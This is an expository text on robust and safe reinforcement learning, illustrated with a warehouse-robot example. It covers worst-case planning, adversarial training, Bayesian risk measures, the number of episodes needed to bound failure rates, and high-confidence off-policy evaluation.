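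Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for the stronger guarantee that the constraint holds almost surely, meaning with probability one. They give aircraft landing as an example of a task that needs this guarantee. They set a budget for the total cost in each episode, include the unspent part in the state, and change the reward to heavily penalise exhausting the budget. This produces an ordinary decision process with no separate constraint, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on it. Because the state includes the budget, one policy can also learn to behave well under different budgets. Sootla and colleagues report that the method can outperform leading alternatives when satisfying the constraint matters most.

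With an infinite penalty, any policy that has some chance of exceeding the budget is worse than one that has none. A program has to use a finite penalty, so a policy that might exceed the budget can still have the higher expected return. If a collision exhausts the warehouse robot's budget and the episode returns $-n$, the long route has the higher expected return only when $n$ exceeds 14,900. With a smaller penalty, the optimal policy crosses the bay and breaks the constraint on one trip in 1,000.

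Even with the right penalty, a robot that starts with no model of its environment cannot be certain of avoiding a danger it has never encountered. Zhao, Chen and colleagues say it is impossible to guarantee strict safety at every step during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. In some environments, no policy can guarantee safety. If the long route also had a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, neither Fast nor Careful would satisfy an almost-sure constraint, and the engineer would have to decide what probability of collision to permit.

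## Planning for the worst environment in a set

A policy that keeps its collision rate below the permitted level in training may exceed that level in use, because the real environment is never exactly like the training environment. The simulated friction may be slightly wrong, or a busy season may bring more forklifts. Robust methods prepare for such differences by looking for the policy with the highest expected return in the worst environment from a specified set.

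### Policies that fit one simulator

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. They used TRPO to train three policies, each on a robot with a different torso mass (3, 6 or 9 units). Each policy became unstable when the mass differed even slightly from the one it had trained on, and the robot fell over when it tried to move.

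This happens because TRPO maximises average return in one simulator, where a gait that gives up some speed for a margin of safety scores worse. Long episodes then magnify small increases in the chance of falling. A robot with a 0.01% chance of falling at each of 1,000 steps completes about 90% of episodes, but only 37% if a heavier torso raises that chance to 0.1%.

### The robust Bellman equation

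Robust decision processes replace each uncertain transition probability with a set of possible ones. Satia and Lave studied such models in 1973, and two 2005 papers, one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui and the other by Garud Iyengar, established the modern theory. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the report behind Iyengar's paper, defines a policy's value as its lowest expected return over all the environments the sets allow. The best policy has the highest such value.

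Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of possible distributions over the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The best achievable value then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The ordinary equation has no minimum, because it uses a single distribution for each action.

Applying the right-hand side once to a state is called a backup. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a narrow aisle that it usually gets through but sometimes jams in. Entering the aisle costs 1 point. The value of the next state is 100 if the aisle is clear and −400 if the robot jams, and there is no discounting. With the nominal jam probability of 1%, the aisle is worth

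$$-1+0.99\times100+0.01\times(-400)=94.$$

If the set allows any jam probability from 1% to 5%, the minimum lies at 5%, and the aisle is worth

$$-1+0.95\times100+0.05\times(-400)=74.$$

The long route is worth 85, so the robot goes through the aisle under ordinary planning but takes the long route under robust planning. Robust planning switches from the aisle to the long route once the set includes jam probabilities above 2.8%.

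Iyengar proves that repeated backups converge to the robust value at the same rate as in ordinary planning, because each backup multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. He also shows that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can achieve this value.

### Rectangularity

These results assume rectangularity, which means that an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst distribution separately for each action in each state, and no choice restricts any other. If 100 state-action pairs have two possible distributions each, the opponent can form $2^{100}$ different environments. But a backup needs to compare only two distributions for each action, because the opponent's current choice doesn't limit its later ones. The minimum over whole environments can therefore be computed step by step, with a separate minimum over a small set of distributions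 at each step.

Without rectangularity this fails, because the most damaging choice in one state can depend on what it implies for the others. In 2013 Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved that the general problem is NP-hard. They also identified a tractable middle case, in which the opponent chooses separately for each state but may have to choose jointly for the actions within it.

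A drawback of rectangularity is that the set can contain environments that cannot exist. Suppose another route has two bends, and the engineer does not know which side of the robot carries the heavier load. A heavier load on the left gives a 5% chance of jamming at the first bend and 1% at the second, and a heavier load on the right reverses the two. Finishing returns 100 and jamming returns −400. In either case, the robot finishes with probability $0.95\times0.99$, so the expected return is 70.25. A rectangular set also allows a 5% chance at both bends, as if the load moved across between them, which lowers the worst expected return to 51.25. If a different route always returned 60, robust planning would choose it, even though the route with two bends has an expected return 10.25 higher in every environment that could exist.

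Rectangularity also lets the opponent choose again each time the robot returns to the same state, although a real floor is usually just as slippery on the next visit. Iyengar proves that this extra freedom makes no difference for a policy that behaves the same way on every visit, since the opponent's best reply is to make the same choice every time. A policy with memory could learn which environment it is in and do better in the milder ones, but the robust value does not reflect that improvement.

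### A mean in the worst environment

The robust equation takes a minimum over environments, but uses an ordinary expectation within each one. A robust policy can therefore still lead to rare catastrophes.

For example, Fast remains the robust choice when the collision probability in the loading bay can be as high as 0.0012, even though at that probability it crashes on about one trip in 830 and its 5% CVaR is −142. Robust planning chooses Careful only when the set includes probabilities above about 0.0015. The engineer could widen the set until the robot avoids the bay, but the set would then no longer describe her beliefs about the warehouse. Widening the set this way would express risk aversion indirectly and distort every other decision that depends on the same probabilities.

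Planning for the worst environment in a set overlaps with optimising CVaR, because CVaR is the lowest mean return under a limited reweighting of outcomes. For example, optimising CVaR at each step means solving a robust Bellman equation whose set allows each next state's probability to rise to $1/\alpha$ times its nominal value. The important distinction is whether the set covers bad luck or only mistakes in the model. Most robust methods for control use sets that describe mistakes in the model.

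### EPOpt and the worst simulators

Exact backups need a table of states, which can't be built for a robot with continuous joint angles. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) keeps the backup but trains a network to estimate values. The training target uses the lowest estimate over the possible next-state distributions. Most other deep-learning versions instead change the episodes that the policy trains on.

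EPOpt trains a policy on the simulators in a population where it performs worst. Rajeswaran and colleagues drew the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia from bell-shaped distributions. For each update, they sampled 240 simulators and ran one episode in each. They then used TRPO to update the policy from only the worst fraction of episodes, such as the 24 with the lowest returns. Starting with such a small share made learning unstable, so they used all the episodes for the first 100 updates and the worst fraction for the next 100.

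The researchers then tested the policies on a grid of physical parameters. The percentiles below show how each policy did in its less favourable tests.

| Training data | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, with the most likely parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All episodes from varied simulators | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 20% of episodes | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
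| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Variety alone accounts for the whole improvement in the mean. Concentrating on the worst 10% then more than doubles the 10th percentile and lowers the mean by only 5%, which is a good trade-off. The 5th percentile rises by only about a third, and concentrating on a smaller fraction hardly raises it further.

EPOpt also made the policy somewhat robust to differences that the training simulators did not include. When every training simulator had a torso mass of 6, the policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass varied in training.

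EPOpt's stated objective is the average return over the worst fraction of *simulators*, ranked by expected return. The algorithm instead ranks single *episodes*, and with one episode per simulator, a low return could come from a hard simulator or from an unlucky run in an easy one. In practice, it therefore optimises a CVaR over both the choice of simulator and the randomness within each episode. This is arguably the better target because it includes disasters within one environment, but a batch can still miss them.

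### Training against an adversary

An engineer has to choose the parameters that EPOpt varies. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argued that listing every possible difference between simulation and reality is infeasible, so they represented the differences as extra forces on the robot. For instance, unexpectedly high friction acts like a force against the direction of motion at the point of contact.

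A second policy, the adversary, learns which forces to apply. It receives the negative of the robot's reward at each step, so the two play a zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary's policy. Training alternates between them. The robot improves for some updates while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary improves while the robot stays fixed, and TRPO performs both kinds of update. The adversary's maximum force plays the role of the uncertainty set. With no force the method reduces to ordinary training, and with too much the robot can never succeed.

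The adversary often learned sensible forces. When a cart was moving quickly under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up and risked running out of track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds. When tested with changed masses and friction, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward than ordinary TRPO policies. The method's effect without any disturbance is less clear. The best adversarially trained policy outscored the best TRPO policy on a running cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418), but scored slightly lower on a swimmer (354 against 358) and the hopper (3,590 against 3,614). The paper's percentile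 plots rank the 50 trained policies by reward, so they are evidence that adversarial training is less likely to produce a bad policy, but they don't measure how often a given policy has a bad episode.

The method's weaknesses became apparent later. Alternating updates may never settle. For example, a robot learns to brace against pushes from the left, the adversary switches to the right, the robot follows, and the cycle repeats. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reviews work that found instability even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, about the simplest setting in control theory. It also repeats the objection that the method has no explicit measure of risk and so cannot be relied on to avoid catastrophes. The objection is fair, since the adversary tries to lower the robot's *average* return.

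*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) again defines the set of environments explicitly. The method's opponent chooses physical parameters within stated limits, and the network that estimates returns takes those parameters as input. The paper compares the method's worst-case performance with that of three others on 19 simulated control tasks, a broader test than in the earlier papers.

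### A monotonic guarantee for the worst environment

Neither EPOpt nor adversarial training guarantees that an update improves the worst case. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, set out to extend TRPO's kind of guarantee to the worst environment in a set. Write $J(\pi\mid e)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, and $e_w$ for the environment where the current policy does worst. Their method, MRPO, starts from a lower bound on the new policy's return there:

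$$J(\pi'\mid e_w)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_e\big[J(\pi'\mid e)\big]-\frac{2\gamma\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[d(e_w,e)\big]-\text{a penalty for changing the policy}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $d(e_w,e)$ measures how much the transition probabilities of the two environments differ along the current policy's trajectories. If the training environments resemble the worst one, a high average return over them implies a decent return in the worst one.

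As with the earlier bounds, the constant is very large. At $\gamma=0.99$ with rewards between 0 and 1, each hundredth of average distance lowers the bound by 198 points, even though no return can exceed 100.

MRPO uses the bound to select training environments. It keeps an environment only if its return exceeds the worst environment's by at least a penalty proportional to the distance between them. Suppose the worst environment returns 50 and the penalty is 20 points per unit of distance. An environment one unit away then needs a return of at least 70, while one a tenth of a unit away needs only 52. Training therefore includes conditions close to the worst ones and distant conditions that the policy handles well, but excludes distant conditions with middling returns.

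The theorem that the worst-case return never falls needs an additional assumption: that successive policies have similar returns in their respective worst environments. Jiang and colleagues justify it by the limit on how far each update changes the policy. That limit makes a large change less likely, but even a modest update can make a different environment the worst one. Suppose the robot takes the east aisle with probability $x$ and the west aisle otherwise. In one possible environment the east aisle is slippery, so east returns 50 and west 90. In the other the returns are reversed. The two expected returns are

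$$90-40x\quad\text{and}\quad50+40x.$$

At $x=0.6$, the worst environment is the one with the slippery east aisle, where the expected return is 66. An update designed to improve the return there lowers $x$ to 0.3 and raises that return to 78. But the return in the other environment falls to 62, so the worst-case return drops from 66 to 62.

The program departs further from the theorem. It measures the distance between environments by the difference in their parameters, multiplied by a tuned constant, because estimating the difference in transition probabilities would take too much computation. It samples 100 environments per update and runs one episode in each, so the environment that appears worst may only have had an unlucky episode. It also uses the worst 10% of environments as its reference, rather than the single worst one.

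The experiments compared MRPO with PPO trained on all the environments and with a version of EPOpt trained only on the worst 10%. The table shows the average return over the worst 10% of sampled environments late in training, with the average over all of them in brackets.

| Task | MRPO | All environments | Worst 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,048 (2,257) | 1,254 (2,250) | 1,440 (1,903) |
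| Cheetah | 2,167 (2,537) | 1,883 (2,970) | 1,279 (1,810) |
| Pendulum | 351 (929) | 239 (907) | 332 (843) |
| Double pendulum | 5,137 (9,185) | 1,355 (8,253) | 5,450 (9,222) |

MRPO had the best worst-case return on five of the six tasks, including two that the table omits. On the cheetah task, though, training on all the environments gave a clearly higher average return than MRPO. EPOpt, which trains only on the worst 10%, did worse on that task than training on everything, even in the worst 10%. That fits the earlier finding that a policy learns badly when most of its successes are thrown away, but EPOpt did much less well here than in its original tests. Each method ran with only four random seeds, and the results for the hopper and the double pendulum varied considerably between them.

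Jiang and colleagues also tested the policies in environments outside the training range, mostly with lower friction. Theorems about the worst environment in a set don't cover environments outside it. All the methods did worse in these tests, but MRPO kept high returns over a wider range than the others.

### Policy gradients for robust problems

More recent theory starts from the fact that the worst environment can change with the policy. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) constructs an example in which the opponent controls what happens after only one state, yet its most damaging choice there changes when the policy changes its action in a different state. For each policy, the robust objective is the lowest of many return curves, one per environment, like the two lines for the aisles. Its gradient is the gradient in the current worst environment,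 except at a corner where two curves cross. A step that is too long carries the policy past the corner, where a different environment is the worst.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) points out that finding the worst case and then taking an ordinary policy-gradient step does not guarantee that the policy's worst-case return will improve or that its worst-case cost will stay within a limit. The paper aims to achieve both at every update. It bounds the difference between two policies' returns when each faces its own worst environment, which is the robust counterpart of the performance difference lemma. Its algorithm estimates the worst dynamics for the current policy, improves the policy within a trust region, and then projects it back to satisfy the cost limit.

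Cost limits add a difficulty, because the environment with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost. For an ordinary constrained process, the best value with the right penalty on cost equals the best value under the constraint, which justifies primal-dual training. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a robust counterexample in which the two values differ. The paper acknowledges that methods with an adjustable penalty might still converge, but the usual argument for them no longer applies. It proposes an algorithm without a penalty multiplier and aims to prove that the algorithm converges. The method is adapted from an approach that improves the reward while the constraints hold and otherwise works to reduce a cost that exceeds its limit.

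*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes worst-case improvement an explicit condition of each update:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\ge J(\pi_k^{\mathrm{wc}}),$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the most damaging disturbed version of $\pi$. The dynamics stay fixed, so this is robustness to interference with the policy's behaviour and not to a different warehouse. The bound that it uses to check the condition depends on average distances between policies over the states visited, which samples can estimate. The program enforces the condition with an adjustable penalty, however, so individual updates can still break it.

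### Conservatism and the alternatives

Critics of robust planning usually object that it sacrifices return to protect against very unlikely environments. If the aisle's true jam probability is 1%, a robot that plans for 5% loses 9 points on every trip. If the set is wide enough, the policy with the best worst-case return may be to leave the robot in its charging bay.

One reply is to let data determine the size of the set. Iyengar describes sets, which he credits to Nilim and El Ghaoui, that contain every distribution $p$ within a KL divergence $t$ of the observed frequencies $\hat p$. For a chosen confidence level, $t$ is a constant divided by the number of observations. The minimum in the backup then reduces to a search over one number, $\lambda$:

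$$\min_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|\hat p)\le t}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\lambda V}\big]-\frac t\lambda\Big\}.$$

The first term is the exponential criterion of Howard and Matheson, here applied to uncertainty about the model.

Suppose the engineer has recorded 100 passes through the aisle, with one jam. At 95% confidence, the set includes jam probabilities up to about 3.5%. The aisle is then worth 81.5 points in the worst case, so the robot goes round. If the engineer instead has 1,000 passes with ten jams, the additional data lowers the upper limit to about 1.7%, which raises the aisle's worst-case value to 90.6, and the robot goes through.

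These sets can exclude dangers that are too rare to appear in the data. If the data contain no jams, any distribution that gives jams a positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the observed frequencies, so the set rules out jams altogether, even after only ten passes. The formula for $t$ is a large-sample approximation, which breaks down in this case. The confidence level also applies to each action in each state separately. If 100 independent sets each contain the truth with probability 95%, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6%. A guarantee for the whole policy therefore needs much wider sets.

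Rajeswaran and colleagues instead used data to update their distribution over simulators after each trial of the policy on a simulated target robot. They started with a distribution far from the target's true mass and friction. Five trials were enough to find a policy that could hop for a whole episode without falling, and 11 gave a good one, while TRPO alone would have needed more than 20,000. But such updates can only reweight the differences that the simulators include. In *Learning Robust Policy Against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2022) warn that robust training can fail when the real disturbance is unknown or too difficult to simulate.

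Another reply is to drop rectangularity and describe how the uncertainties are connected. In the example with two bends, a set containing only the two possible loads would give the correct worst-case return of 70.25. This is easy to calculate for two environments, but with many connected states the hardness result applies, and designers have to settle for approximations or policies that are only locally optimal.

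Bayesian methods instead give each possible environment a probability based on prior beliefs and data, and apply a risk measure across environments. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the aisle's jam probability is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The aisle is then worth 94 points in the first case and 74 in the second, or 92 on average. At a risk level of 30%, its CVaR over environments is 87.3, which is higher than the long route's 85. At 20%, it is 84, which is lower. At 10% or below, it equals the robust value of 74. The engineer can thus use the risk level to choose how cautious to be, from planning for the average environment to planning for the worst one.

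Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, extend this approach beyond expected cost. The quantity they calculate within each environment can be any convex function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which covers some risk-sensitive objectives and constraints. A designer can therefore treat bad luck and ignorance of the environment as separate risks. In general no Bellman equation holds for this combination, so they use a policy gradient. For CVaR, this is the average of the gradients from the worst sampled environments.

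They prove that the method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, with an error of order $T^{-1/2}+r^{-1/2}$ after $T$ updates that use $r$ sampled environments each. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many updates and 100 times as many environments per update, or 10,000 times the computation. A stationary point need not be the best policy. They also prove that, in a version that keeps collecting data from the real environment, the best policy for the Bayesian objective converges to the best policy for the true environment.

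Until those data arrive, the result depends on the prior. If the engineer thought there was only a 1% chance that the jam probability was 5%, the aisle's 30% CVaR would be 93.3 and the robot would use the aisle. If the prior excluded that possibility, the aisle's CVaR would be 94 at every risk level.

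## What a limited number of episodes can prove

The engineer has to learn about the real warehouse from a limited number of trips, whether she plans for a set of environments or weighs them by probability. A confidence level refers to the data sets she might have collected, not to a share of episodes, so "With 95% confidence, the mean return exceeds 88" does not mean that 95% of episodes return more than 88.

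Suppose the engineer records 100,000 trips by Fast, in 100 shifts of 1,000 trips each. A typical 95% lower bound on the expected return $J$ is then about 88.2 points per trip. Yet 26% of shifts have two or more collisions, and any such shift averages 79.8 points or less per trip. With 10 million trips, the bound would rise to about 89.7, but 26% of shifts would still average below 80.

A claim about most episodes says just as little about the mean, because it ignores how bad the remaining episodes are.

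### How many episodes a claim needs

To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$, the engineer needs enough clean episodes to push $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the probability that $n$ independent episodes all miss such a failure, down to 5%:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{3}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
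| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, after no failures | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, after one failure | about 4,740 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 100,000, after no failures | about 300,000 |
| Whole return distribution known to within one percentage point | 18,445 |

The test also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails once in 2,000 episodes meets the one-in-1,000 requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. A policy that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

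Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car maker for whom a single accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without an accident.

Evaluations of language models have the same limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by one model in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, this shows only that the rate is below about 0.11%.

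Measuring a failure rate takes many more episodes than ruling out a high one. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that fails in about 0.036% of simulated episodes. At that rate, it takes around 2,800 episodes on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. An estimate based on 100 failures would have a typical relative error of 10%.

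The last row of the table comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a return is at most $x$, and $\hat F(x)$ the share of $n$ recorded returns that are at most $x$. Then

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 gives 18,445 episodes. The inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, and for every value of $x$ at once.

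A margin of one percentage point is coarse for Fast, because it is ten times the collision rate. If 0.1% of the recorded trips end in a collision, the true rate could be as high as 1.1%. The engineer can still correctly conclude that the 5% VaR is 100, but her lower bound on the 5% CVaR is −2,122, while the true value is −102. Her lower bound on the 1% VaR is −10,000, while the true value is 100.

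### Testing a policy on another policy's records

An engineer may want to test a new policy before it controls a robot, using only episodes recorded under the old one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm for this. The user chooses a minimum expected return and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy whose expected return is below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. A natural minimum is the expected return of the policy already in use.

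The method sets some of the recorded episodes aside as test data and uses the rest to choose a candidate policy. A candidate that looks best on some set of episodes owes part of that to luck, so it needs a test on others. The algorithm then estimates the candidate's expected return by importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each test episode by

$$w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

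where $\pi$ is the old policy and $\pi'$ the candidate. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the average of $w(\tau)R(\tau)$ is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi')$. Finally, the algorithm calculates a lower confidence bound from the weighted returns and accepts the candidate only if the bound exceeds the minimum.

For example, the robot that tosses a coin to choose its route has logged 1,000 trips, half of them through the loading bay. To evaluate Fast, the engineer gives each trip through the bay a weight of 2 and each long trip a weight of 0.

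The guarantee depends on how the engineer calculates the bound. Suppose traffic is heavier and one crossing in 500 ends in a collision, so that Fast has an expected return of 79.8, which is worse than Careful's 85. There is a 37% chance that none of the 500 crossings ended in a collision. If none did, the estimate for Fast is 100, and a Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, gives a 95% lower bound of about 95. She would therefore replace Careful with a worse policy at least 37% of the time, even though the test's nominal error probability is 5%.

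Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption by using only the smallest and largest possible weighted returns, −20,000 and 200. But the resulting bound is 782 points below the estimate, so no policy could pass with this many episodes. The engineer has to choose between a test that can fail when disasters are rare and one that needs far more data to approve any policy.

Repeating the test can increase the chance of accepting a bad policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh also proposed running the algorithm repeatedly to produce a series of improvements. Their paper gave an error probability of at most $2\delta$ for this version, which Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrects to at most $k\delta$ over $k$ rounds. With $\delta=5\%$ and ten rounds, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy could be as high as 50%. To keep the total at 5%, the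 engineer would have to run each of the ten tests at 0.5%.

### Where importance weights fail

Careful never enters the bay, so its records contain no information about what happens there. If Careful entered on 1% of trips, an evaluation of Fast would give each crossing a weight of 100, and the result would depend on a small part of the data.

Long episodes make the weights vary widely even when the policies are similar. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses the first with probability 60%. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 100 steps the average weight is still 1, but the median is about 0.13 and the average squared weight is about 50. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 such episodes contain about as much information as 20 episodes of the new policy. If the episodes last 200 steps, 1,000 of them contain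 less information than a single episode of the new policy.

*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that weighted returns often have heavy upper tails, which make confidence intervals hard to estimate. When returns are never negative, a sample usually misses the few enormous weights, so the estimate tends to be too low, which is the safe direction. But when returns can be large and negative, a sample that misses a heavily weighted collision makes the new policy look better than it is.

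One way to limit the weights is to test policies that stay close to the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compared its own method with high-confidence policy improvement. The candidates for high-confidence policy improvement were blends of a trained policy and the baseline, in steps of 10%, and the test returned the blend with the highest lower bound.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the baseline only where the learned policy abstains, and deploys the combined policy if a lower bound on its improvement over the baseline is positive. In the paper's experiments with 500 samples or fewer, choosing the policy with the highest estimated value did better than the safe methods. With 1,000 samples or more, the new method found improvements more often than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement.

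*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that generate $N$ responses and return the one with the best score. The rule allows an $N$ above 1 only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive. The bounds are built to hold simultaneously for all $N$, since the same data are used to choose $N$. However, the proof covers only the limit of large samples, and the guarantee concerns average quality.

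### Other definitions of safety

With enough data, high-confidence policy improvement would replace Careful with Fast, because Fast has the higher expected return. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define what to avoid instead. For each kind of undesirable behaviour, the user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a trained model behaves unacceptably, and an error probability $\delta$. A Seldonian algorithm, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, has to satisfy

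$$\Pr\big(g(A(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

where $A(D)$ is the model that algorithm $A$ returns from data $D$. If no candidate passes the test, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution.

The framework also applies to problems other than control. The University of Massachusetts group that developed it gives the example of predicting students' grades from their entrance exams, with data on 43,303 students. A user could require the average prediction error to be nearly the same for men and women. Seldonian ML, the project's toolkit site, also lists insulin dosing and sepsis treatment as applications.

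Defining safety to cover rare harm doesn't reduce the data needed to prove that a policy is safe. In the warehouse, the engineer could require a collision rate below one in 2,000. This rules out Fast, provided that the test uses a valid bound, but approving any policy takes 5,990 trips without a collision. With only 1,000 trips, she can show at best that the rate is below 0.3%, so the algorithm finds no solution even if every trip followed Careful.

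The Baseline Bootstrapping method, SPIBB, avoids rejecting a whole policy just because some of its actions lack data. The user sets a minimum count. If the data contain fewer examples than this of an action in a given state, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It assigns the state's remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

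Suppose the baseline enters the bay on 1% of trips and the minimum count is 20. After 500 trips the records contain about five crossings, so the new policy keeps crossing on 1% of trips, whatever the outcomes of those five. After 5,000 trips there are about 50 crossings, and the algorithm can change that rate. In heavier traffic, with one collision per 500 crossings, there is a 90% chance that none of the 50 ended in a collision. If none did, the robot switches to the bay on every trip and its expected return falls from about 85 to 79.8. A count of 20 is enough to average out ordinary noise, but protection against rare collisions needs thousands of crossings. SPIBB's formal guarantee, which also concerns the expected return, requires a much larger count than 20.

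### Bounds on the whole return distribution

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, use importance sampling to estimate the new policy's entire return distribution from another policy's records:

$$\hat F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1_{\{R_i\le x\}},$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. For each $x$, this is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the new policy returns $x$ or less. The weights need not add up to $n$, so the estimate can exceed 1.

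The unequal weights also rule out the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Chandak and colleagues instead choose several values of $x$ and calculate a confidence interval for $F$ at each, dividing the permitted probability of error among them. Because $F$ never decreases as $x$ rises, an upper limit at one value also applies to all lower values, and a lower limit applies to all higher ones. Together, the intervals form a band that contains the whole of $F$ with the stated confidence.

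To get a lower bound on VaR or CVaR, the engineer calculates the measure for the upper edge of the band, which is the distribution that puts as much probability as possible on low returns. The bounds for the mean, the variance and every quantile come from the same band, so they all hold simultaneously at the band's confidence level.

Choosing the values of $x$ well can give a much tighter lower bound on CVaR. Suppose 10,000 trips by Fast itself include ten collisions, and the engineer has decided in advance to check the probability of a return below 100. A standard interval for a proportion gives 95% confidence that this probability is at most 0.17%. The 5% CVaR is then at least −243. The earlier inequality gave a bound of −2,122, even with nearly twice as many trips.

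This calculation works only because no trip can return less than −10,000. If a fire could lower a trip's return by a million points, a fire rate of 0.03% would still be consistent with 10,000 trips without a fire, and that rate alone could lower the 5% CVaR by about 6,000 points. No amount of data gives a lower bound on the mean or on CVaR unless the engineer can also bound the worst possible return.

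Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of diabetes treatment, a recommendation system and a small navigation task. Its bounds on the mean were competitive with those of a specialised method, and its bounds on the variance often needed about a tenth as much data as those of an earlier technique. Bounds on CVaR and variance took more data to tighten than bounds on the median. Resampling the recorded episodes gave much tighter bounds, but without guaranteed coverage. As is usual with such weights, the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

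If the warehouse may change after the test, the engineer can widen the band by the largest change she expects in $F$ at any point, although she cannot determine that amount from the data. For Fast, each additional tenth of a percentage point lowers the bound on the 5% CVaR by 202 points.

### A bound for the next episode

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee about a single outcome. Suppose the engineer has recorded 999 trips, and the next trip comes from the same distribution. The next trip is equally likely to have any rank, from worst to best, among all 1,000. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of returning less than the 50th-lowest recorded return, whatever the shape of the distribution.

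The 95% here accounts for chance in both the recorded trips and the next trip. An engineer who wants a claim about all future trips can treat these two sources of chance separately. With 95% confidence, at least 99.9% of episodes have returns at least as high as the lowest of 2,995 recorded returns. By the same argument as before, if more than 0.1% of episodes fell below that value, 2,995 trips would have had less than a 5% chance of missing them all.

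Conformal methods can build such a bound around any prediction. If a network predicts each trip's return from the time of day and the load, the engineer can measure how far returns fell short of predictions on a separate set of trips, then subtract a suitable quantile of these shortfalls from the next prediction. The resulting bound is valid even if the network predicts poorly, though it will then be loose.

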